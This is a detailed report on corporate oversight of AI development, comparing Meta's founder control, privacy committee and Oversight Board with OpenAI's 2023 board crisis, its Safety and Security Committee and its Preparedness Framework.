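These terms let Zuckerberg reduce his ownership without losing votes. He owns about 13.4% of Meta. If he sold the first 20% of his new shares, he would own about 12.1%, or 6.7% if he eventually sold them all. In both cases he would keep 60.6% of the votes, if nothing else changed. Any further dividend would let him sell more without giving up votes.

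### What the special committee obtained

According to Rijo, the committee met 33 times over eight months and turned down Zuckerberg's first request. Dina (2026) reported in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* that in August he asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package. If he had received those shares and sold them all, he could have kept his voting majority while owning about 0.6% of the company. The committee called the request "excessive" and offered a dividend that would cover his tax bill, which Meta would pay only if the tax passed.

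Zuckerberg wanted a deal that did not depend on one tax, to avoid negotiating again if other places proposed something similar. He also asked why the committee should care about preserving the ratio between his votes and his ownership, and cited other companies whose founders kept control with small stakes. At one point the committee members discussed resigning.

On September 6 he told the committee that he would need to start moving out of California by mid-September. At a board dinner on September 9 he said he would list his Palo Alto home on September 13, and he warned the committee that employees would notice and comment. The two sides agreed on terms on September 14.

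The committee negotiated the dividend down from 20 shares to one, avoided a pay package and spread out most of Zuckerberg's stock sales. But Zuckerberg won a permanent class of non-voting shares that did not depend on the tax. He could also sell about $23.8 billion of stock at once, roughly twice the potential tax bill. The reported terms include no expiry date for his extra votes and no vote by the other shareholders.

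Two pension funds and two individual investors sued on October 27 to stop the plan before it takes effect. They argue that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to leave California and to block any issue of new voting shares. They call the first threat empty because the tax would apply to anyone who lived there on January 1, 2026, so moving in the fall would not have spared him. But moving might have protected him from later taxes, and the directors also wanted him near his staff. The second threat seems more serious, because Meta expected to need the money and he could replace a board that defied him.

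The investors also dispute the committee's independence. Xu had told the other directors about his friendship with Zuckerberg but said it would not affect his judgment. According to the complaint, he has also given at least $2 million to a political committee fighting the tax. If the court agrees with the investors, Meta will find it harder to use the committee's approval to defend the deal. The same question of independence would arise if a committee of Meta's directors reviewed an AI model that Zuckerberg wanted to release.

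AI was central to the talks, mainly as a reason to raise money and keep Zuckerberg close. The committee called it "crucial" that he remain near Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's models. None of the reported terms gives directors any power over safety criteria or releases. The omission is striking because the board was already rewriting the certificate of incorporation, the one document a later board could not change alone. Zuckerberg had publicly promised the directors a role in AI safety a month before the deal, so he would have struggled to explain refusing to write that role into the certificate.

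### The plan Meta abandoned in 2017

Meta, then called Facebook, announced a plan for non-voting shares in April 2016. Zuckerberg wanted to give most of his wealth to philanthropy without losing control. Reuters (2016) reported that a shareholder sued two days after the announcement. The following week SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit authority, filed its own complaint, arguing that the plan would preserve his voting power "into perpetuity" (SEPTA, 2016). According to Shen (2016), the terms would also have let him keep control while he spent two years in a government post.

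Unlike in 2026, Facebook put the plan to a shareholder vote, but Zuckerberg cast the deciding votes. The court combined more than a dozen lawsuits over the plan into one class action, according to Justia's summary of a later ruling, *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*. In 2017, shortly before the trial, Facebook withdrew the plan at Zuckerberg's request. It spent more than $20 million on its defense and paid the shareholders' lawyers more than $68 million.

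A union pension fund then sued to recover the cost of what it called a "costly, yet failed attempt" to preserve Zuckerberg's control, according to Courthouse News' *Institutional Investor Calls Out Zuckerberg's Plan to Dilute Facebook Stock*. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of that case because the fund had not first asked Facebook's board to bring the claim. No court decided whether the 2016 plan was fair to other shareholders.

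The threat of a trial stopped the 2016 plan for non-voting shares after the directors and the shareholder vote had failed to. It might work again, but Meta has a stronger business reason this time. The main purpose in 2016 was to let Zuckerberg give away stock, whereas Meta can now point to hundreds of billions of dollars in possible AI spending.

### How other shareholders vote

Meta reports votes on Zuckerberg's control only as totals for all shares, without separating out other shareholders' votes. In 2026, its board opposed a proposal to report the votes of each share class separately. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that backed the proposal, argued that separate reporting would help shareholders and the company judge support without changing anyone's voting rights.

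One can still estimate how other holders voted by subtracting Zuckerberg's votes from the totals, assuming he followed the board's recommendations. The blog corpgov did this in *Meta AGM Results* for the May 27, 2026 meeting, using the totals from Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The percentages exclude abstentions.

| Proposal in May 2026 | All votes in favor | Estimated support among other holders |
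|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Change the dual-class share structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Report results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

Supporters of equal voting put their support among outside shareholders at 88% in 2025, in a statement on *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page run by the investor network PRI. An earlier PRI entry gives 84% for 2024.

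The AI proposals, by contrast, would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. If every share had carried one vote, the proposal on AI data use would have received about 27%, compared with about 70% for the proposal on the share structure. Both AI proposals concerned data, so the votes on them are weak evidence of what investors think about dangerous capabilities. But they give little reason to expect equal voting alone to produce stricter oversight of AI.

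There was no proposal for an independent chair in 2026. The closest recent vote, in May 2024, was on whether the lead independent director could add items to the board's agenda over Zuckerberg's objection. Almost 60% of shareholders other than insiders supported the change, according to SHARE, a Canadian responsible-investment group that helped file the proposal. Zuckerberg's votes defeated the proposal. The lead independent director can now put items on the agenda, so the outside support may have had some effect.

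Zuckerberg's influence is clearest in director elections, where his support can keep directors on Meta's board even if most other investors do not support them. John Elkann, who attended fewer than 75% of his board and committee meetings in 2025, received 82.7% of all votes in May 2026 but only about 44.6% of those not held by Zuckerberg. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that recommends board candidates, received about 56.3% of the other holders' votes, and both directors kept their seats.

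### The case for and against founder control

Meta's board defends the share structure by arguing that it lets directors and managers focus on the long term. A founder whom investors cannot remove can spend heavily on research that may take years to pay off. The same protection could help with safety, because if a model needed another six months of work, Zuckerberg could delay its release and accept the lost revenue without fearing that shareholders would dismiss him.

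Some evidence supports the general argument. Jordan, Kim and Liu (2016), in *Growth Opportunities, Short-Term Market Pressure, and Dual-Class Share Structure*, compared American dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of shares. The dual-class companies faced less short-term pressure from investors, measured partly by how many of their shares belonged to institutions that trade often. Their sales also grew faster, and they spent more on research relative to their size.

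The argument against founder control is that nobody can correct a founder who makes bad decisions. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders at these companies held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the capital, a far smaller gap than Zuckerberg's. Companies tended to be worth more when insiders owned more of the capital, and less when they held more of the votes. Since founders choose their share structures, other differences between companies might explain this pattern. The study therefore also used traits that predict dual-class shares but should not directly affect value, such as whether the company is named after a person. The estimates were similar but less statistically certain.

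In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) found that as the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership widened, chief executives earned more, companies made more acquisitions that reduced shareholder value, and capital spending added less to that value. Zuckerberg's $1 salary does not fit the finding on pay. The finding on capital spending is more relevant to Meta, which expects to spend at least $135 billion on capital projects in 2026. Class C shares would let the gap between insiders' votes and ownership at Meta widen further.

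The benefits of founder control also seem to fade as a company ages. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones in the years after they went public. The dual-class companies started out more valuable, but the advantage disappeared within six to nine years. For his speech *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, examined 157 companies that had gone public with dual-class shares. Seven or more years later, those whose founders could keep their extra votes forever traded at a significant discount to those whose extra votes would expire. Meta went public in 2012, so it is well past the age at which these studies found a benefit.

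All of this research measures value to shareholders, who would not bear most of the harm if a Meta model helped someone attack a hospital or build a weapon. A company could be a good investment and still release dangerous models. Zuckerberg may become more dependent on investors if Meta has to sell hundreds of billions of dollars in Class C shares. These shares carry no votes, but investors can refuse to buy them, and may be less willing to pay for them if Meta keeps delaying its models.

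## Meta's privacy committee and Oversight Board

Meta already has experience with bodies meant to limit Zuckerberg's discretion. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required the company to set up a privacy committee of its board of directors. Around the same time, Meta chose to create the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who rule on what people may post on its platforms. The Oversight Board is separate from the board of directors.

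### The 2019 privacy settlement

The FTC first ordered Facebook to improve its privacy practices in 2012. In 2019 it alleged that Facebook had broken that order by misleading users about how to control their data and what other companies could see, and by failing to run an adequate privacy program. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC said the new privacy committee would end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over decisions affecting users' privacy.

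The terms are in the *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2019). They took effect in April 2020 and last for 20 years, or longer if the government sues Meta for breaking them.

Under the order, a nominating committee of independent directors chooses the privacy committee's members. The full board can reject these choices, but it cannot appoint or remove privacy committee members without the nominating committee's recommendation. The same rule applies to the board's nominations for its own seats. Privacy committee members must be independent and know enough about compliance and data protection to do the job.

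The nominating committee decides who meets these tests. The order excludes Meta's executives and employees, but a friend or business partner of Zuckerberg can qualify if the nominating committee thinks the relationship would not affect that person's judgment. Zuckerberg's votes also elect the nominating committee's members to the board.

### Protection from removal

The order made Facebook add a clause to its certificate of incorporation that protects privacy committee members. Shareholders need two-thirds of all votes to remove a member for good-faith work on the committee or on a pretext. Zuckerberg controls 60.6% of the votes, so he would need support from about 15% of the votes he does not control. Share buybacks could in principle lift him past two-thirds, but Meta would have to retire roughly 500 million more Class A shares.

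Zuckerberg cannot repeal the clause while the order is in effect, because the order forbids Meta from changing it. Meta must therefore keep the clause in its new certificate.

However, the clause does not cover re-election, so Zuckerberg could elect someone else in place of a committee member who has annoyed him. He would have to wait for the annual meeting and get a replacement nominated, perhaps by nominating one himself as a shareholder. The clause mainly prevents him from dismissing a member during a dispute.

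### What the committee and the assessor see

Every quarter, Meta's managers must brief the committee on the privacy program, the company's compliance with the order, and any serious risks they have found or not yet fixed. They must also review the whole program with the committee once a year.

The committee also gets information from an outside assessor, a privacy professional who examines the program. The committee and the assessor meet at least quarterly, and managers must leave for part of each meeting. Meta selects the assessor, but the committee and the FTC must approve the selection, and Meta cannot remove the assessor unless a majority of the committee agrees.

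The assessor reports to the FTC every two years, after an initial report on the program's first 180 days. Each report must identify weaknesses and explain the evidence behind its findings. Those findings cannot rely mainly on statements from management. Meta must give the assessor all relevant material except what it can reasonably claim is legally privileged.

The assessor sees more detail than the directors do. Before Meta launches or changes a product, its staff must assess the privacy risks and record their decision. If the risks are significant, they must also list the safeguards they decided not to use and explain why. The assessor receives these records at least 21 days before each quarterly meeting with the committee. Zuckerberg also receives them in a quarterly report, which the order does not require Meta to send to the committee.

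The order also does not give the committee a vote on individual products. The committee only reviews the privacy program and has a say over some appointments. A committee with the same powers over AI could learn that a model was unsafe and still have to ask the full board to stop it.

The order also requires Meta to report to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside company or app has probably misused the data of 500 or more users, and to send updates until it has dealt with the problem. A similar rule for AI would have required a detailed report on the hacking incident that Meta disclosed in August 2026.

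### What Zuckerberg must certify

The order names Zuckerberg as the executive who must certify compliance for as long as he runs Meta. Each quarter, he and the privacy compliance officers must tell the FTC that the privacy program meets the order's requirements in all material respects and that Meta has corrected or disclosed every serious failure it knows of. Once a year, they must certify compliance with the entire order.

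Zuckerberg may base his certification on his own knowledge, statements from staff, and summaries of product reviews and incidents, and he does not have to investigate further. But the FTC warned in 2019 that a false certification could expose the signer to civil and criminal penalties, which gives him a personal reason to read the summaries carefully.

### The dissents and the FTC's later allegations

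The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two, according to a news report that News Sniffer archived. The dissenters, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, objected that it shielded Facebook's officers and directors from claims over past violations. Slaughter would have preferred to take Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. Shareholders later sued the directors over the same privacy failures and the settlement.

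Chopra also argued that the order left Facebook's business model alone, since the company could still decide how much data to collect as long as it documented its decisions. The order's text largely supports him. It bans a few practices, such as targeting advertising with phone numbers that people gave for account security, but it mostly requires Meta to assess and document risks without specifying which risks are too high. Directors who checked only whether Meta's staff had followed the AI safety framework would likewise not be judging whether the risks were too high.

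In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaching the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). The agency alleged that flaws in Messenger Kids, a chat app, had let some children talk to people their parents had not approved, and that some app developers had kept access to private data after Facebook promised to cut them off. According to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*, the FTC claimed that the Messenger Kids flaws violated a federal children's privacy law. At a hearing before the FTC (2024), Meta's lawyer said the company "vigorously" disputed the allegations.

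Most of the alleged conduct took place before the privacy committee existed, so it is little help in judging the committee's work. The assessor's first report is better evidence. It documented several gaps in the new privacy program, which the FTC cited in its case. The FTC received the report regardless of whether Meta's directors intended to act on it.

Meta (2026) reported in a quarterly filing that the FTC had proposed to ban it from using minors' data commercially, to change the composition of its board and to limit its ability to launch products. Under the proposal, Meta could not have launched new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program fully complied. Zuckerberg's AI plan, as announced, gives no outsider comparable power over releases.

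### Where the order stands in 2026

Meta has so far prevented these changes by arguing that only the federal court can alter the settlement. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, from January 2025, concluded that the commission could alter it without the court. An appeals court revived Meta's challenge that May, and the FTC paused its own case in July.

In April 2026 the government asked the district court to reject Meta's latest motion, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that by mid-November a lawyer for Meta had argued before the judge that the court has exclusive jurisdiction. Meta's separate suit challenging the FTC's structure as unconstitutional has been on hold since June 2025, according to the FTC's *Semiannual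 Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). The original order remains in force during these disputes.

Since Meta disbanded the separate privacy committee in June 2025, the audit and privacy committee has overseen the privacy program. The order allows this as long as the committee's charter is suitable, but a committee with other duties has less time for privacy than a dedicated one.

There appears to be no public record of the privacy committee opposing Zuckerberg. Because its meetings are private, outsiders cannot tell whether it changed his mind, agreed with him or deferred to him. Other authorities have continued to punish Meta over privacy. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about its data practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Some of the false statements date from the aftermath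 of the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, before the committee existed.

### How the Oversight Board works

In 2018, Zuckerberg proposed an independent body for content disputes, when Facebook was being criticized over its role in violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar and over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of users. According to Meta's *Creating the Oversight Board*, the company consulted experts and the public, drafted a charter and established an independent trust. It announced the first 20 members in May 2020, and the Board began hearing cases that October. Meta planned to expand the Board to 40 members, but it still had 20 in August 2026.

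A trust holds the Oversight Board's money so that Meta's managers do not control it. Meta put in $130 million in 2019, promised another $150 million in 2022, and by 2025 had committed at least $35 million a year through 2027. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to add more.

Members serve three-year terms. Under the charter, the trustees can remove members for breaking a code of conduct, but not for their decisions. In Aswad, Carozza and colleagues' *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, the Board's four co-chairs stress that Facebook could not fire them over rulings it disliked. Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the trustees must all agree to any change to the charter. Zuckerberg's votes at Meta therefore give him no direct way to replace the members, who are more secure in their posts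 than Meta's directors.

The Oversight Board's binding power is much narrower, though. It can order Meta to take down or restore a post, and Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. On everything else, the Board can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly but can reject.

In a 2023 case from Cambodia, the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then the prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor and Board member, says in Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino's *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (2026) that the members feared Hun Sen would expel Facebook from the country. Meta removed the video, but it refused the Board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months.

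### The Oversight Board's record

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations, wholly or partly. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Board, and the 75% figure is the Board's own count. It counts a small change in wording the same as a major reform, so it does not show how often Meta gave up something it valued.

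Meta's compliance with binding decisions is stronger evidence. Yoshino said Meta had never defied one, even in the Cambodian case, where it had something to lose. But he thought the recommendations had mattered more, because many of the disputed posts involved obvious mistakes. He credited the Board with getting Meta to label manipulated media after a case about an altered video of Joe Biden.

Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the Board's creation from inside the company, made a similar point in the same discussion. Senior people at Meta who had once tried to kill the Board told her they had come to value it, and she thought it did hard thinking that Meta's policy staff would otherwise have to do. Her account suggests that advice can influence a company that wants help.

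The Oversight Board has had trouble getting complete information from Meta. In 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a program that gave high-profile users' posts extra review before removal. Aswad and colleagues explain that posts that broke the rules could stay up for days during this review, when they were spreading fastest. The Board later made more than 30 recommendations about the program. It had no assessor with a legal right to Meta's records, so it had to rely on Meta and on leaks to the press.

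After six years of rulings, the Board still criticizes and overrules Meta. In September 2026 it called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", as Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board overruled Meta's decision to leave up a fake video that contained hate speech against refugees. A month later it criticized Meta for removing posts about the "No Kings" protests in the United States and an election in Brazil. Meta blamed technical glitches, as Combs (2026) reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*.

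### The January 2025 policy change

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace independent fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which users write. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech and cut back automated enforcement against less serious violations. It did not consult the Oversight Board before making these changes. In its 2026 filing, Meta described them as a way to further free expression and reduce excessive enforcement.

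The charter did not require it to. The Board can overrule Meta on whether a particular post breaks its rules and can object that a rule violates human rights, but Meta writes the rules. When the Board issued its first decisions on the changes in April 2025, the new rules had been in force for more than three months. The Board criticized Meta for acting hastily and urged it to assess the effects on human rights, but could not restore the old policy.

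Meta has since planned to test Community Notes abroad in 16 more countries, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Meta* (2026), a German news report. The Board saw benefits for free expression and warned against abolishing independent fact-checks, but Meta can proceed despite the warning.

On paper, Meta's AI plan has directors approve the criteria as well as review releases, which gives them a power the Oversight Board lacked in January 2025. That power would have little effect if executives could accept a finding that a model fails and then relax the criteria until it passes.

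### Proposals to extend the Oversight Board's model to AI

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up independent bodies that decide specific questions and publish their reasons. The members would have fixed terms, irrevocable funding and protection from removal without cause. In October 2026 the Oversight Board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*.

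The Board has also begun to study AI, publishing research in July on ten commercial models from six providers. EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* reported that the models refused an average of 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries with stronger protections. The Board called for independent oversight as Meta hands more content moderation to AI in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. But Meta does not appear to have offered the Board any say over the release of models.

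Kevin Frazier, who hosted the discussion with Yoshino and Klonick, doubted that the model would transfer easily. He argued that a panel can recognize a call for violence but would struggle to find the expertise and time to judge whether a company should deploy an AI agent that might replace thousands of workers. Speed would also be a difficulty, since the Oversight Board normally allows itself up to 90 days for a case, longer than the two-month lead that Zuckerberg values. The number of cases would be less of a problem because Meta releases only a few major models a year.

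Klonick said TikTok and others had considered creating their own oversight boards but decided against it because their reputations were not suffering as badly as Meta's. Yoshino feared that AI companies, too, would wait for a crisis before creating one. Just Security published a proposal for several overlapping watchdogs, of which company oversight boards would be only one part. The proposal listed the Oversight Board's origin inside Meta among the board's flaws.

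### What Meta's AI plan shares with the earlier bodies

| | Privacy committee | Oversight Board | AI plan, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Court order that the FTC can enforce until at least 2040 | Charter, trust and Meta's commitment to obey rulings | Zuckerberg's public statement |
| Main powers | Approves some appointments and reviews the privacy program | Decides individual cases and advises on policy | Approves safety criteria and reviews releases |
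| Information | Regular briefings from managers and an outside assessor | Mostly what Meta provides, plus public comments and its own research | Not stated |
| Removal of members | Two-thirds of votes if the reason is committee work; annual elections still apply | Trustees can remove them for misconduct, but not for decisions | A majority of votes, which Zuckerberg holds |
| Scope | Personal information | Content on Meta's platforms | Model releases |
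| Publication | Assessments go to the FTC | Publishes decisions with reasons | Not stated |

The AI plan relies on Meta's directors, as the privacy committee does. It began as a promise Zuckerberg made while Meta was under public pressure, which is also how the Oversight Board started. Meta has not said that the plan includes an outside assessor, a certification signed by Zuckerberg or published decisions.

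The directors' existing protection from removal would not help them much on AI safety, because it covers only their privacy work. The two-thirds rule would protect a member of the audit and privacy committee who objected to a new use of people's data, but if the same director voted against releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon, Zuckerberg could remove them with his own votes.

The 2019 order already covers some AI products. Meta must review the privacy risks of any new product that uses personal information, which would include an AI agent that reads a user's messages. But staff carry out that review, and a model could pass it and still be dangerous in other ways.

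Meta could voluntarily give its AI reviewers most of the privacy committee's advantages by hiring an assessor, guaranteeing access to test results and having Zuckerberg certify each release. But while the FTC can take Meta to court for abandoning its privacy commitments, a voluntary AI plan would have no equivalent enforcer unless Meta accepted one by contract or a government imposed one.

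## OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman and its Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has no controlling founder, so its chief executive, Sam Altman, cannot replace the board alone. The directors dismissed him in November 2023 but agreed within five days to reinstate him, and all but one of those who had voted to dismiss him left the board. OpenAI has since created the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that can stop a model's release even when the company's safety rules would allow it.

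### The board's legal position in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. By 2023 the nonprofit's board also controlled the for-profit company that sold ChatGPT. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the for-profit company but had no seat on the board and could not vote for directors.

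The board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

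The directors didn't need anyone else's consent to dismiss Altman. In their announcement they gave one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no examples.

### Five days of pressure

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft had already offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. The signatories complained that the board had given them no written evidence for its accusation. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

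The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy some of the employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back, although they had no voting power over it.

The directors appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Late on November 21 they agreed to reinstate Altman. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman did not get his board seat back at first. The new directors agreed to commission an outside review.

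No court or shareholder had overruled the old board. Its directors could have kept their seats, but the company would have had few employees and perhaps no means of pursuing its mission. A committee that delayed one model would probably not provoke a mass resignation, but its members would know that a determined chief executive with the staff's support had once beaten a board that held all the formal power.

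### The directors' account and the company's

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also accused him of repeatedly giving the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In *The Economist* that month, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance at AI companies cannot reliably withstand pressure from profit incentives.

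The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review the new board had promised. It interviewed former directors and executives and examined more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to that summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

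Sutskever gave more detail in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. He thought the board had rushed because its members were inexperienced. His testimony supports both the directors' claim that they had specific grievances and the law firm's finding that they had not investigated them fully.

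The dismissal is relevant to safety even though neither account describes a fight over whether to release a particular model. Directors who rely on management for information cannot oversee a release if they do not believe what the chief executive tells them.

### From an advisory committee to one that can halt releases

The OpenAI board founded the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The committee was therefore advising a board that included Altman on decisions made by his staff. Five senior employees also joined the committee, including the chief scientist and the head of security.

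That August, Zico Kolter, who directs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, joined both the board and the committee. OpenAI (2024) highlighted his research on AI safety and on how well models withstand attempts to misuse them. A month later, the committee became an independent board committee, with Kolter as chair and Altman no longer a member. According to Fortune (2024), the committee had previously made recommendations but could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches.

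| | May 2024 | September 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors on the committee | Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Sam Altman | Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Kolter remains chair; Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| Answers to | The full board | The full board | The nonprofit's board |
| Power over releases | Recommends | Can delay a release, along with the full board | Can require safeguards or halt a release |

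In its September 2024 post, OpenAI promised that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would then oversee launches "along with the full board". The wording left some doubt about whether the committee could delay a model if the rest of the board disagreed.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's dismissal and reappointment of Altman in 2023 "kicked off the company's effort to restructure", according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in October 2025 they accepted a different plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the nonprofit kept control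 of it.

The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI was a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Meta was never a charity, so no official has the same role there.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detailed terms of OpenAI's restructuring. The nonprofit holds Class N shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, although neither California nor Delaware describes that power as exclusive. Like a founder's high-vote shares, the Class N shares separate control from ownership, because the nonprofit owned only about 26% of the company when the restructuring closed. Unlike a founder, however,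 the nonprofit is a charity whose directors owe their duties to its mission.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the company's. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release", even if a model meets the company's risk thresholds. Its authority also covers model development, whereas directors under Meta's plan would review only releases. When the company's directors decide a safety question, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to everything the committee's members do in that role.

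The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions that affect safety and security. The phrase suggests that these actions require the committee's consent, but the right must be "consistent with current practice", which OpenAI had described as briefings plus a power to delay. That sounds more like a veto. The contract might settle the question, but the agreement only requires OpenAI to give it to California's attorney general, not to publish it.

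### How secure the committee is

The committee's chair, Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all meetings of the board and its committees. He must also receive everything the company's directors regularly receive and any other safety information they get. He can therefore follow the business without being responsible for its profits. But he has no guaranteed source of information outside management comparable to the assessor in Meta's privacy settlement, so executives who kept a problem from the company's board could also keep it from him.

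Only the committee's chair has to stay off the company's board. Delaware required the nonprofit to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who are not on the company's board within a year. California's version requires one "current" nonprofit director besides the chair to be off the company's board. If "current" means someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, a newcomer would satisfy Delaware's condition but not California's. If it doesn't, the two conditions are the same.

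The committee takes its powers from a resolution that the nonprofit's directors adopted on September 15, 2024. The nonprofit's board can therefore change those powers, and it can also replace the committee's members. The board must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority but does not need permission. A San Francisco court decides disputes between the two sides about their agreement. Either attorney general could probably discourage an open attempt to weaken the committee, but would find it harder to notice if the committee's members stopped asking difficult questions.

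Critics disagreed about how much the states had won. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, calling it a "critical foundational requirement". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen considered the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The old board arguably tried to do that in 2023, but its defeat on balance supports Weissman's argument.

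A public share sale would not automatically weaken the nonprofit's control. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to create new shares that vote for directors, with exceptions for Class B shares. The nonprofit's board could also give up its Class N shares. It must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to losing its sole right to appoint directors.

A public listing could still increase the pressure on the committee. In 2023, investors helped bring Altman back even though they had no votes, and employees had a pending share sale to protect. Once OpenAI's shares trade publicly, shareholders could see within minutes how much a model's delay had lowered the share price.

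### The Preparedness Framework and the Safety Advisory Group

Most safety decisions at OpenAI never reach directors. Staff make them under the Preparedness Framework, a frontier safety framework first published in December 2023, a month after Altman's return. Under that version, an internal advisory group sent its recommendations to company leaders and the board at the same time. Leaders made the decisions, but the board could override them, according to Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*, a summary of a news report.

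OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It covers dangerous AI capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and the Critical threshold if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

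The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, reviews the test results and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision, which the Safety and Security Committee can review and the board can reverse.

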